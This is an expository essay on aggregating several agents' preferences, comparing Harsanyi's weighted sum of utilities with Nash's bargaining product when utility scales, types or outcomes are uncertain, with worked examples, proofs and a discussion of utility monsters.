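# Adding or multiplying utilities when other agents' preferences are uncertain

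## Utility functions, and what one agent may not know about another's

Preference aggregation is the problem of making one choice for several agents who want different things. An arbitrator faces it in a dispute, and so does a council that can afford only one road when two villages want it. Economists and philosophers usually describe what each agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They can then add the numbers, perhaps giving some agents more weight than others, or multiply them. With a fixed number of agents, the option with the largest sum also has the largest arithmetic mean, and the option with the largest product has the largest geometric mean. The two averages often lead to different choices. Whoever chooses seldom knows the utility functions for certain, and this uncertainty affects which average looks sensible.

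### From gambles to numbers

In this literature, a utility function represents an agent's preferences over gambles. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it also prefers P to R (transitivity). If it ranks Q between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two it prefers (the independence axiom). Such an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

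To construct an agent's utility function, we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), which introduced the product rule, explains gambles with the example of a Mr. Smith who may get a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith likes the Cadillac best and no car least, and would give up a sure Buick only for a better than 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac, the Buick has utility 0.7.

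The numbers 0 and 1 were an arbitrary choice for representing Smith's preferences. If u represents those preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles only if one is such a rescaling of the other. So the zero and the unit are free choices, made separately for each agent.

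Rescaling an agent's utility function preserves comparisons between that agent's own gains. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that these comparisons can be defined by the agent's choices. Smith gains more in moving from A to A′ than in moving from B to B′ exactly when Smith prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A. No such test exists for the claim that Smith gains more than Jones, which is an interpersonal comparison. It needs a common unit, and neither person's choices between gambles can supply one.

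Harsanyi also distinguishes comparisons of gains from comparisons of levels. Deciding which friend would get the most out of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert requires comparing gains, while deciding which friend is worst off, in order to help them, requires comparing levels. Adding utilities requires only comparisons of gains. It needs a common unit but not a common zero, because moving one agent's zero changes every option's total by the same amount.

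One can always choose a unit by convention. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure how far an AI agent's preferences differ from those of the person it acts for. They shift each utility function by a constant and divide it by a measure of its size, so that two functions become identical exactly when they represent the same preferences. This is enough to compare preferences, but it gives no evidence that one normalised unit is worth as much to one person as to another.

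### Adding and multiplying

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out both rules for any number of agents, as part of a study of agents so far apart in the universe that they can never communicate. The ingredients are the same as in ordinary bargaining. The feasible set F contains every combination of expected utilities that the available options can give the agents:

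$$F=\{(EU_1(\sigma),\dots,EU_n(\sigma)) : \sigma\in\Sigma\}$$

Here Σ contains all the options and all lotteries over them. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) lists what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. In practice people may also argue about d, since "no agreement" could mean that everyone goes their own way or that everyone carries out their threats.

The weighted sum picks the point x in F that solves

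$$\max_{x\in F}\ \sum_i w_i x_i$$

with weights wᵢ of zero or more. A theorem of Harsanyi's, which the next section takes up, is the main argument for this form. The weights do two jobs at once: they express how much each agent should count, and they convert one agent's units into another's. Doubling an agent's weight and doubling all that agent's utilities have the same effect, so a weight of 2 on its own does not reveal which of the two someone had in mind.

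The Nash product works with gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max_{x\in F,\ x_i\ge d_i}\ \prod_i (x_i-d_i)^{\alpha_i}$$

The exponents αᵢ are positive, add up to 1 and play the part of weights. Nash derived the equal-exponent version for two people from a short list of axioms. With every αᵢ equal to 1/n the expression is the geometric mean of the gains. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

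$$\log\prod_i (x_i-d_i)^{\alpha_i}=\sum_i \alpha_i\log(x_i-d_i)$$

The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, provided that some option gives everyone a gain. Changing the unit of one agent's utility does not change the winner, because multiplying agent i's gains by c adds the same constant, αᵢ log c, to every option's score. The weighted sum lacks this property, called scale invariance, unless the weights change to compensate.

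In Nash's own example, the product rule and an equal-weight sum disagree about whether Bill should give Jack a ball. Bill and Jack can barter nine objects, each with a known utility for each of them. Under the product rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, the ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the gains are 14 and 4. The product falls to 56 but the sum rises to 18, so the equal-weight sum leaves the ball with Bill. But Nash notes that the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary, and tripling all of Jack's utilities doesn't change Jack's preferences. The ball is then worth 3 to Jack and 2 to Bill, so the sum rule also gives it to Jack, while the product rule recommends the same trade as before.

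The product also weights agents implicitly. Near its chosen point, it ranks small changes just as a weighted sum would, with weight αᵢ/(xᵢ − dᵢ) on agent i, which is the derivative of αᵢ log(xᵢ − dᵢ). Bill's and Jack's weights are in the ratio 1/12 to 1/5, so a small gain for Jack counts for more than an equal gain for Bill. Treutlein observes that every efficient outcome, meaning one that no alternative improves for someone without hurting anyone else, maximises some weighted sum. The rules differ in where the weights come from, since someone who adds must supply them from outside, while multiplying lets the feasible set and the disagreement point determine them.

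Weights set from outside can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. A common proposal is to rescale each agent's utilities to have the same variance across the options, and then add them. Treutlein gives a two-player case in which both players get 0 without a compromise, but the normalised sum selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other, so the first would do better to stay out. The Nash product cannot select such an outcome, because it is maximised only over outcomes that leave no agent below the disagreement point.

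### An hour of machine time

The rest of the discussion uses a simpler example, in which two agents, A and B, have one hour of machine time to divide. If A gets a share x of the hour, A's utility is x and B's is k(1 − x), where k is a positive number. If they cannot agree, both get a utility of 0.

Suppose everyone knows that k = 2. The equal-weight sum is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x, which is largest at x = 0, so B gets the whole hour. The product is x · 2(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½, so each gets half an hour. A's utility is then ½ and B's is 1, for a total of 1.5, compared with 2 when B gets the whole hour.

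| Rule | A's time | B's time | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nash product | ½ hour | ½ hour | ½ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Defenders of the sum rely on the 2 being a real comparison between A and B when they say that B gets twice as much from every minute and that giving A half an hour wastes the difference. If the 2 is only an accident of how someone wrote down B's preferences, they could as well have written 1, and the sum would then be 1 for every division and favour none. Under the product, rescaling B's utility by a factor k multiplies every option's score by k, so the ranking stays the same.

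Tossing a coin for the whole hour gives A an expected utility of ½ and B an expected utility of 1, the same as the even split. The product rule multiplies these expected utilities, so it rates the two options equally, even though the toss will leave one agent with nothing. If we instead multiplied the utilities after the toss and then averaged over the outcomes, the coin toss would score 0 rather than ½. The sum is the same whether we average before or after adding.

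### Four things one may not know

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. Without that assumption, "uncertainty about the other's utility function" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

A may not know the scale of B's utility, which is k in the example. Even if A knows what B would choose over all gambles, A may have no idea whether an hour means more to B than to A. Observing more of B's choices will not help, since they look the same for every positive k. Many economists have held that there is no fact here for A to be ignorant of. Harsanyi disagrees. He argues that psychological laws, together with a person's make-up and history, determine how much that person gets from a given position. Our estimates of those laws are poor, so our judgements will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but that does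 not make them meaningless.

Uncertainty about what another agent prefers is a different problem, because that agent's choices would resolve it. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced the standard way to describe this uncertainty. The difficulty was an infinite regress, since my move depends on what I believe about your utilities, on what I believe you believe about mine, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that chance draws each player from a population of possible "types", each consisting of a utility function and a set of beliefs. All players know the probabilities of the draw, but each sees only their own type.

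Ignorance of type can be narrow. In one case that Harsanyi mentions, everybody knows that a player wants more money rather than less, but nobody else knows how much risk that player would take to get it. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) build an example on this. Two players must allocate an indivisible dollar to one of them and may use a lottery to do so. If they fail to agree, each gets 25 cents. Let winning the dollar have utility 1 and losing it 0 for both. The 25 cents then has utility 0.25 for a risk-neutral player and 0.5 for a risk-averse player whose utility is the square root of the money. When these utilities are known, maximizing the Nash product gives the risk-averse player a 62.5 per cent chance of the dollar and the risk-neutral player 37.5 per cent, whereas two risk-neutral players would toss a fair coin.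 So the product depends on attitudes to risk, though not on k. An equal-weight sum on this 0-to-1 scale is the same for every lottery over the dollar, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

Agents may also not know which decision problem they will face. A and B could know each other's preferences perfectly and still not know how many hours the machine will run tomorrow, or which of them will have work for it. Harsanyi lists ignorance of utilities, of what acts lead to, and of which acts are open to a player, then treats all three as uncertainty about payoffs. For instance, an act that a player cannot take is treated as one with a payoff so low that the player would never take it. This loses nothing when predicting play, but when choosing between averages it hides the fact that agents who do not know which problem is coming can agree on a policy for all of them, accepting a loss in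 one problem in exchange for a gain in another.

Finally, an agent may not know who they will turn out to be. This is usually a thought experiment in which philosophers ask which arrangement a person would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whose place in it they will occupy. The veil does not by itself determine which rule the person should use to choose. If they have an equal chance of being anyone and utilities share a common unit, maximising their expected utility means maximising the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. Maximising the expected logarithm of their utility gain instead means maximising the product of everyone's gains. The philosopher John Rawls would look to the position of the worst off, which, as Harsanyi notes, requires comparing levels of utility, not gains.

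### Before, during and after

How an agent evaluates an arrangement depends on what that agent has learned. Economists distinguish three stages. Ex ante, nobody knows their own type or anyone else's. At the interim stage, each agent knows only their own type. Ex post, everyone knows everyone's type. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which they measure agents' welfare and in whether they account for agents' incentives to misreport what they know.

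A change can be an improvement ex ante but not at the interim stage. Suppose that A is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that under a new sharing rule a cautious A would gain 3 units, a bold A would lose 1, and B would be unaffected. Ex ante, A expects to gain 1 unit and favors the rule. At the interim stage, a bold A knows it would lose 1 unit and objects. By the interim standard, as van Damme and Lang state it, one rule improves on another only if every type of every player likes it at least as well and some type likes it better. Any possible type of A can therefore block a change, even if A is not actually that type.

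The Nash product uses an arithmetic mean over the outcomes of a coin toss, within each agent, and a geometric mean across agents. Uncertainty about an agent's type could be handled with either mean. If B might have either of two utility functions, one can average over them and give B a single factor in the product, or give each possible B a factor, as though three agents were bargaining. The same choice arises for an unknown k, for a future decision problem, and for one's own identity behind the veil. One therefore has to decide which mean to take over each kind of ignorance, and over which agents.

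## The case for adding: expected weighted sums

Utilitarianism holds that the best act is the one that produces the largest total well-being, but for most of its history it had no argument for adding well-being up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for the doctrine but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955 from premises that don't mention addition, and it is still the main reason for adding rather than multiplying.

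### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that an observer ranks options on behalf of n agents. The observer could be a person or an institution, and the options include lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

1. Each agent's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so agent i maximises the expected value of some utility function Uᵢ.
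2. The observer's ranking meets the same conditions, so the observer maximises the expected value of some function W.
3. The observer respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If some agents prefer the first lottery and the rest are indifferent, the observer prefers the first.

It follows that there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

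$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b$$

To see why, take two lotteries that give every agent the same expected utility. All the agents are indifferent between them, so by the third premise the observer is too. The observer's verdict on a lottery therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities that it gives the agents. Call that list u and the observer's valuation of it F(u). Now take a second lottery with list v, and run the first with probability t and the second otherwise. Because the agents maximise expected utility, the mixture gives them the list tu + (1 − t)v. Because the observer does so as well, the mixture is worth tF(u) + (1 − t)F(v). Hence

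$$F(tu+(1-t)v)=tF(u)+(1-t)F(v)$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves mixtures in this way. The weights are positive because F must rise when one agent gains and no other agent loses.

The example of the hour of machine time shows where the product conflicts with these premises. Suppose again that B gets twice as much utility as A from each minute. A coin toss for the whole hour gives both agents the same expected utilities as an even split, so the observer must be indifferent between the toss and the split. But an observer who maximises expected utility values the toss halfway between giving the hour to A and giving it to B, so the even split can't be better than both. The product rule scores the even split at 0.5 and giving the whole hour to either agent at 0. Anyone who multiplies expected utilities therefore has to give up the independence axiom, and some defenders of the product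 accept this.

Multiplying the utilities after the toss and then averaging would keep the axiom but break the third premise. The toss would score 0, while a division in which A and B each use 0.49 of the hour and waste the rest would score 0.49 × 0.98, or about 0.48. The observer would choose the wasteful division even though A and B would both prefer the toss.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how an AI acting for humanity should combine people's preferences, extends this to a general warning that an AI maximising the expected value of anything other than a weighted sum risks making a choice that everyone thinks is worse. The argument requires only a weak form of unanimity, in which the AI prefers one option to another if everyone does, and assumes that there are two options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose that everyone is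 indifferent between P and Q. If we mix a small chance of C into P and the same chance of D into Q, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance. By continuity, the AI can't prefer Q to P. Swapping C and D shows that it can't prefer P to Q either, so it must be indifferent, as the proof above requires.

Many people's first objection is that adding utilities neglects equality. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, an essay defending sums, argues that the premises require the observer to adopt the agents' own attitudes to risk without adding any caution. If A and B don't mind gambling for the hour, the observer can't favour an even split for being safer or fairer. If they do mind, their utility functions are already concave, so the sum will favour sharing. Someone who thinks equality matters beyond this has to reject a premise, usually the second, because it seems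 less obvious that a group should rank lotteries as a rational individual does.

### What the weights are, and what they measure

An observer who gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1 values a division of the hour at 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, and so gives the whole hour to A. An observer with equal weights gives it all to B. Both observers satisfy all three premises. If A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, the observer is indifferent among all divisions. In this example, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for some division in the middle.

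Harsanyi saw early on that different observers might use different weights. He later proposed choosing the units of the agents' utility functions so that the weights were equal. This is possible for any set of positive weights, because multiplying a utility function by its weight only changes its unit. Mongin and Pivato regret this choice because no assumption of the theorem supports it. Even once the units are fixed, the weights may not be unique. If A and B have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 3 produce the same ranking as weights of 2 and 2.

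Several later results constrain the weights further. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem for all possible combinations of utility functions at once, which makes the weights the same for every combination but doesn't determine what they should be. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, derive the weights from perception, setting each person's weight to the inverse of the smallest difference in utility that the person can notice. This is one of several ways of choosing a common unit.

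The economist Amartya Sen raised a further objection, which John Weymark developed in a 1991 survey. Suppose that someone prefers $500 for sure to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. With a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function U, this means that

$$U(500)-U(0)>U(1000)-U(500)$$

The only evidence for the inequality is a choice between gambles, so it doesn't show that the first $500 benefits this person more than the second. If U is the square root of the money, the first $500 adds about 22.4 to U and the second adds about 9.3. Ranking gambles by the cube of their expected utility puts them in the same order, but on that scale the gains are about 11,200 and 20,400, so the second is larger. The cube is useless for calculating expected utilities, but nothing in the person's preferences shows that it is a worse measure of well-being than U.

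Utilitarians add up well-being, which may differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their utility. Harsanyi's observer, who adds the utilities, then adds the square roots of well-being. That formula gives extra weight to gains for the badly off, so philosophers call it prioritarian rather than utilitarian.

Harsanyi thought this objection had little force. If Sen agreed that the observer should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, he replied, then refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation" (quoted by Greaves in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was entitled to miss it. If someone with cubic packages asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer until we decide whether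 "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. On this account, talk of well-being before the 1940s was indeterminate in the same way. People could order lives from worse to better, but their usage didn't settle what made one gain twice as large as another. Harsanyi's proposal made a vague word precise, so there was no independent quantity that he could have confused with utility.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer by adding assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can be interpreted as utilitarian. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that both critics had ignored, but still finds the reply inadequate. Mongin and Pivato point out that the fiercest critics move from "utility might not measure well-being" to "utility does not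 measure well-being", which needs separate evidence.

To someone choosing an act, the weights matter more than the name of the quantity, because an observer who accepts the three premises maximises a weighted sum whatever the quantity is. But the dispute affects where the weights could come from. If well-being is the square of utility, a unit of utility brings more well-being to someone who already has a lot of utility, and no constant weight can convert utility into well-being. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on the meaning of well-being, accepts that the theorem establishes only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

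### Adding when the utilities are uncertain

So adding requires judgements about how much is at stake for each agent, and the observer will usually have to guess. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, uses an example about five kindergarten children to argue that we should want to make such guesses. Four of them prefer alternative x and one prefers y. Knowing only this, Pearce would choose x. Then a messenger explains that under x each of the four gets to pick 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce now chooses y. In a second version, Pearce learns only about the children's feelings. The four say that x would be better, "I guess", and want to go back to playing, while under x the fifth would fall into a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. Pearce again leans towards y.

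An expected sum reproduces both verdicts. Before the messenger speaks, the observer has no reason to think the choice matters more to one child than to another. If the expected utility gap between the alternatives is g for each child, the four who prefer x outweigh the fifth by 4g to g. After the messenger speaks, the fifth child's expected gap is far larger than the other four gaps combined, so the sum favors the alternative that child prefers.

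The news doesn't affect the Nash product in the same way. If each child has a utility of 1 for the alternative it prefers and 0 for the other, and a failure to agree would leave every child at 0, then a lottery that picks x with probability q has the product q⁴(1 − q). This is largest at q = 0.8, so the rule gives x an 80 per cent chance whether the fifth child stands to lose a toy or her life.

To write the expected sum in general, let h be a hypothesis about everyone's utilities, with probability p(h). Under h, agent i has the utility function uᵢʰ and the weight λᵢʰ. The observer chooses the option x that solves

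$$\max_x\ \sum_i\sum_h p(h)\,\lambda_i^h\,u_i^h(x)$$

The observer computes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities under each hypothesis, then averages these sums. The average makes sense only if the weights put utilities on a common scale across hypotheses as well as across agents. Multiplying every agent's weight by 10 under one hypothesis doesn't change the ranking of options under that hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis count ten times as much in the final choice.

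The formula also follows from applying Harsanyi's theorem to a larger group, with one member for each possible version of each agent. An observer who maximises expected utility and respects unanimity among all these versions must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem gives each version a single weight, without showing how much of it reflects the version's probability and how much reflects its importance.

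The probabilities have to be the observer's own, or else shared. According to Mongin and Pivato, if two agents differ in both their utility functions and their probabilities, but agree about at least one pair of prospects, then no observer who maximises expected utility can respect their unanimous preferences in every case.

Things become much simpler when the observer knows each agent's utility function and is unsure only of the weights. Then uᵢʰ is the same function uᵢ under every hypothesis, and one can take it outside the inner sum:

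$$\sum_i\sum_h p(h)\,\lambda_i^h\,u_i(x)=\sum_i\bar\lambda_i\,u_i(x),\qquad \bar\lambda_i=\sum_h p(h)\,\lambda_i^h$$

Only the mean of each weight matters. Suppose that an hour of machine time is worth 1 to A and is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 3 to B, in the same unit. The mean is 1.6, so B gets the whole hour, exactly as if the observer had been certain of 1.6. The spread of the guesses makes no difference, and being unsure is no reason in itself to give A a share. (The means do depend on the unit in which the observer expresses the guesses.)

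This shortcut fails if the observer is also unsure what an agent prefers. Suppose a council must choose between two roads, and a villager is equally likely to be a farmer for whom the east road is better by 10 or a commuter for whom the west road is better by 1. The east road leads by an expected 5 to 0.5, because the villager has more at stake when they prefer it. Multiplying the mean weight of 5.5 by the chance of each preference would instead give a tie.

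### Equal division from ignorance

With the machine, adding gives one agent everything because each minute is worth as much as the last. An extra pound, however, usually means less to someone who already has many. The economist Abba Lerner used this in *The Economics of Control* (1944) to argue that a planner who wants the largest total satisfaction, but doesn't know how much satisfaction each person gets from income, should divide income equally. Meade called the proof "interesting and elegant" in his review, *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"* (1945).

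A planner has 100 pounds to divide between two people. One gets utility √x from x pounds, and the other gets 2√x. If the planner knows who is who, she maximizes the sum of their utilities by giving 20 pounds to the first and 80 to the second, because an extra pound then adds the same utility for either person. The sum is √20 + 2√80, or about 22.4. The product of their utilities, √x · 2√(100 − x), is largest when each gets 50 pounds, which gives a sum of about 21.2.

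Now suppose that each person is equally likely to be the one with 2√x. Lerner starts from the equal division and considers moving 10 pounds from one person to the other. If the money goes to the right person, the total rises by 0.60. If it goes to the wrong one, the total falls by 0.82. The loss is larger because, on average, the pounds are worth more to the person who gives them up than to the person who gets them. A planner who gambled on the 20–80 division would do worse, with a total of 22.4 or 17.9 and an average of 20.1. The rule about mean weights also gives equal division, because both people have √x with a mean weight of 1.5.

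| What the planner knows | Rule | Division | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has 2√x | Sum | 20 and 80 | 22.4 |
| Who has 2√x | Product | 50 and 50 | 21.2 |
| Either person may have it, with equal chances | Sum | 50 and 50 | 21.2 |
| Either person may have it, with equal chances | Product | 50 and 50 | 21.2 |

Adding and multiplying utilities can lead to the same choice when the planner doesn't know the other agents' preferences. Once the planner learns something about them, the choices differ, because a planner who maximizes the sum uses the new information to raise the total by 1.1, while one who maximizes the product doesn't use it.

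Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" was not rigorous and showed how to do without it. He imagined sorting people into classes whose members have the same capacity for enjoying income. If income is statistically independent of that capacity, every class has the same average income. Everyone within a class has the same utility function, so moving a pound from a richer member to a poorer one always raises total utility, and equal incomes within the class are best. Since the class averages match, incomes are then equal across the whole society.

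Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, kept the probabilities but showed that the result doesn't depend on adding. Stewart (2021) sets out this version in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*. It assumes a fixed total income, concave individual utility functions (each extra pound adds no more than the one before), and an equal chance that any person has any of the functions. Social welfare may be any increasing function of people's utilities that treats them symmetrically and is itself concave. Let F be the welfare that results from assigning a list of incomes to the utility functions. There are n! ways of assigning the list y, which we can write as ỹ(1), ỹ(2) and so on, and their average is the equal division z. Since F is concave,

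$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{k}F(\tilde y(k))\ \le\ F\Big(\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{k}\tilde y(k)\Big)=F(z)$$

The left side is the expected welfare of the unequal list. For two people, 20–80 and 80–20 average to 50–50, which gives at least as much welfare as the expected welfare of a gamble between them. The geometric mean of positive utilities is increasing, symmetric and concave, so Sen's theorem applies to both it and the sum.

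The case for equal shares depends on both conditions, concavity and symmetric ignorance. If the utilities are x and 2x, every division has an expected total of 150, so equal shares do no better than any others. If they are x² and 2x², equal shares have an expected total of 7,500, but giving everything to either person yields 15,000. If the planner's ignorance isn't symmetric, equal shares can fail even with concave utilities. Suppose the utilities are √x and 2√x again, but the planner is 75 per cent sure that the second person has 2√x. The mean weights become 1.25 and 1.75. With square-root utilities the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the two people get about 34 and 66. Lerner also knew that the total isn't fixed, and accepted that equality would have to compromise with incentives to produce.

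Some economists have objected to inferring equal chances from ignorance. Ian Little wrote, "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". Sen answered this objection too, by dropping the probabilities and looking for the division with the best worst case. Under some further mild conditions, this is again the equal division. In the example, it guarantees 21.2 regardless of which person has which preferences, while every other division could yield less.

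Stewart takes an intermediate approach, representing complete ignorance by the set of all probability distributions. Most decision rules that extend expected utility to such sets permit equal division, but many also permit very unequal divisions. Suppose one person has the utility function x and the other has √x. Equal shares of 100 give a total utility of 57.07 whichever person has which function. A division of 99.75 and 0.25 gives 100.25 if the first person has the function x and 10.24 if not, so an optimistic rule that ranks divisions only by their best case favors it over equal shares. Ignorance therefore supports equal division only with equal chances or a fairly cautious decision rule that doesn't require them.

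### An agent with a very large scale

Friedman doubted that Lerner had found the right reason for equality. He imagined that someone invents a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction and finds a hundred Americans who are such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximizing total satisfaction requires giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept this distribution. He didn't think one could avoid the question by saying that nobody can measure such capacities, because talk of them is empty unless measuring them is at least conceivable. He concluded that equality is more fundamental than maximizing total satisfaction.

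Uncertainty removes the problem only if it is symmetric. Suppose that A's utility is certainly √x, while B's is √x with probability 0.99 and 1,000√x with probability 0.01. That one per cent chance raises B's mean weight to 10.99, so B gets about 99 of the 100 pounds. If A had the same one per cent chance, they would get 50 each.

The utilitarian's first reply to the monster objection is that a large utility number may come only from the choice of unit, in which case a small enough weight cancels it. A defender of Harsanyi's theorem gives this reply in the discussion below *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. It doesn't help with Friedman's hundred, whose larger satisfactions are real by stipulation.

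For those cases, *Total utilitarianism is fine* appeals to diminishing returns. When Alice values a good at 1 unit per kilogram and Bob at 2, maximizing the sum gives everything to Bob. The essay attributes our discomfort with this to the fact that real people would value each additional kilogram less. How much this helps depends on the shape of the utility function. With square-root utilities, a person whose weight is 100 times larger gets 10,000 times the income, which is Friedman's ratio. With logarithmic utilities, the ratio of incomes equals the ratio of weights, so the same person gets 100 times as much.

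The remaining option is to accept the verdict. If giving B the money does more good than giving it to A, then splitting it evenly loses most of that good, and we may be reluctant only because nobody can imagine being such a creature. Pearce's fifth child is a partly similar case, since one person's stake outweighs everyone else's, and hardly anyone objects to letting her have her way.

A utilitarian who can't accept this might reduce an agent's weight just because that agent would otherwise get nearly everything. But the weights would then depend on what there is to divide, rather than on a judgement about how much each agent has at stake. This is no longer Harsanyi's method, and it comes close to what the Nash product does.

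## The case for multiplying: the Nash product

An observer can stop one agent from getting nearly everything by lowering that agent's weight, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how far to lower it. The Nash product removes the need to choose a weight. Nash derived it by asking what two rational people would regard as a fair bargain when the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. He wrote down a few conditions the bargain should meet and proved that only maximizing the product meets them.

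### Four axioms

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from every feasible set, given a disagreement point. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, restates Nash's conditions for any number of players:

1. Efficiency: no other feasible point is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the players trade places, they all get the same.
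3. Scale invariance: rewriting a player's utility function with a new unit or a new zero changes the numbers but not the chosen outcome.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule would not have chosen anyway doesn't change its choice.

Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He didn't list scale invariance as a separate axiom, because he had already pointed out that preferences don't determine the unit of utility.

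The fourth axiom is the controversial one. Nash defended it by imagining two people who would settle on a certain bargain if they could choose from a large set. They should be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the other bargains. That would leave them with a smaller set, so they should settle on the same bargain when choosing from the smaller set too.

Nash avoids Harsanyi's conclusion because none of the axioms requires the group to have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries.

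### The proof

We set both players' disagreement utilities to 0 and find the feasible point with the largest product of utilities. The third axiom lets us choose units freely, so we can choose them to make this point (1, 1).

Now no feasible point can have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, and write it as (1 + a, 1 + b), with a + b greater than 0. A lottery that gives this point with probability t and (1, 1) otherwise would also be feasible, and its product would be

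$$(1+ta)(1+tb)=1+t(a+b)+t^2ab$$

When t is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the product exceeds 1. That contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product.

The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can draw a square that contains the set, has one side along this line, and is symmetric between the players. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities, and efficiency would require the highest such point, which is (1, 1). The feasible set is part of this square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) must be its solution too. Changing back to the original units gives the point that maximises the product. The same argument works for any number of players.

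In the machine example, where B gets twice as much utility as A from each minute, the fourth axiom isn't needed. Doubling A's utilities makes the feasible set symmetric, so the other three axioms already give each agent half an hour. The fourth axiom matters when no rescaling of utilities can make the set symmetric.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derives his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself, in which each player acts independently. The second derivation doesn't rely on judgements about what a solution should look like.

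### Where the weights come from

The claim that no feasible point adds up to more than 2 is useful outside the proof. Let x be the point that the product rule chooses among n agents. In the original units, every feasible point y satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i-d_i}{x_i-d_i}\ \le\ n$$

and x itself reaches n. So with the product's implicit weights, 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ), x maximises the weighted sum over the entire feasible set, not just among nearby points. With Bill's and Jack's weights of 1/12 and 1/5, the trade that the product rule chooses scores 2, and the one in which Bill keeps the ball scores about 1.97.

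Someone who sees only one choice can't tell whether the chooser was adding or multiplying. The difference shows across several choices, because the weights implied by multiplying change with the options.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a single division. With the machine, the weights are 2 for A and 1 for B. This is the only ratio at which every division has the same weighted sum, so the product is needed to select the even split.

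One can also run the argument backwards. Take any efficient point x that gives everyone a gain, and let wᵢ be positive weights for which x maximises the weighted sum. Then x is the unique maximum of the weighted product with exponents

$$\alpha_i=\frac{w_i(x_i-d_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-d_j)}$$

So a group that reaches an efficient bargain of this kind behaves as if it were maximising some weighted product, whatever procedure it used. Multiplying utilities hardly restricts the outcome if the exponents can be chosen freely. Nash's answer is definite because the symmetry axiom makes the exponents equal.

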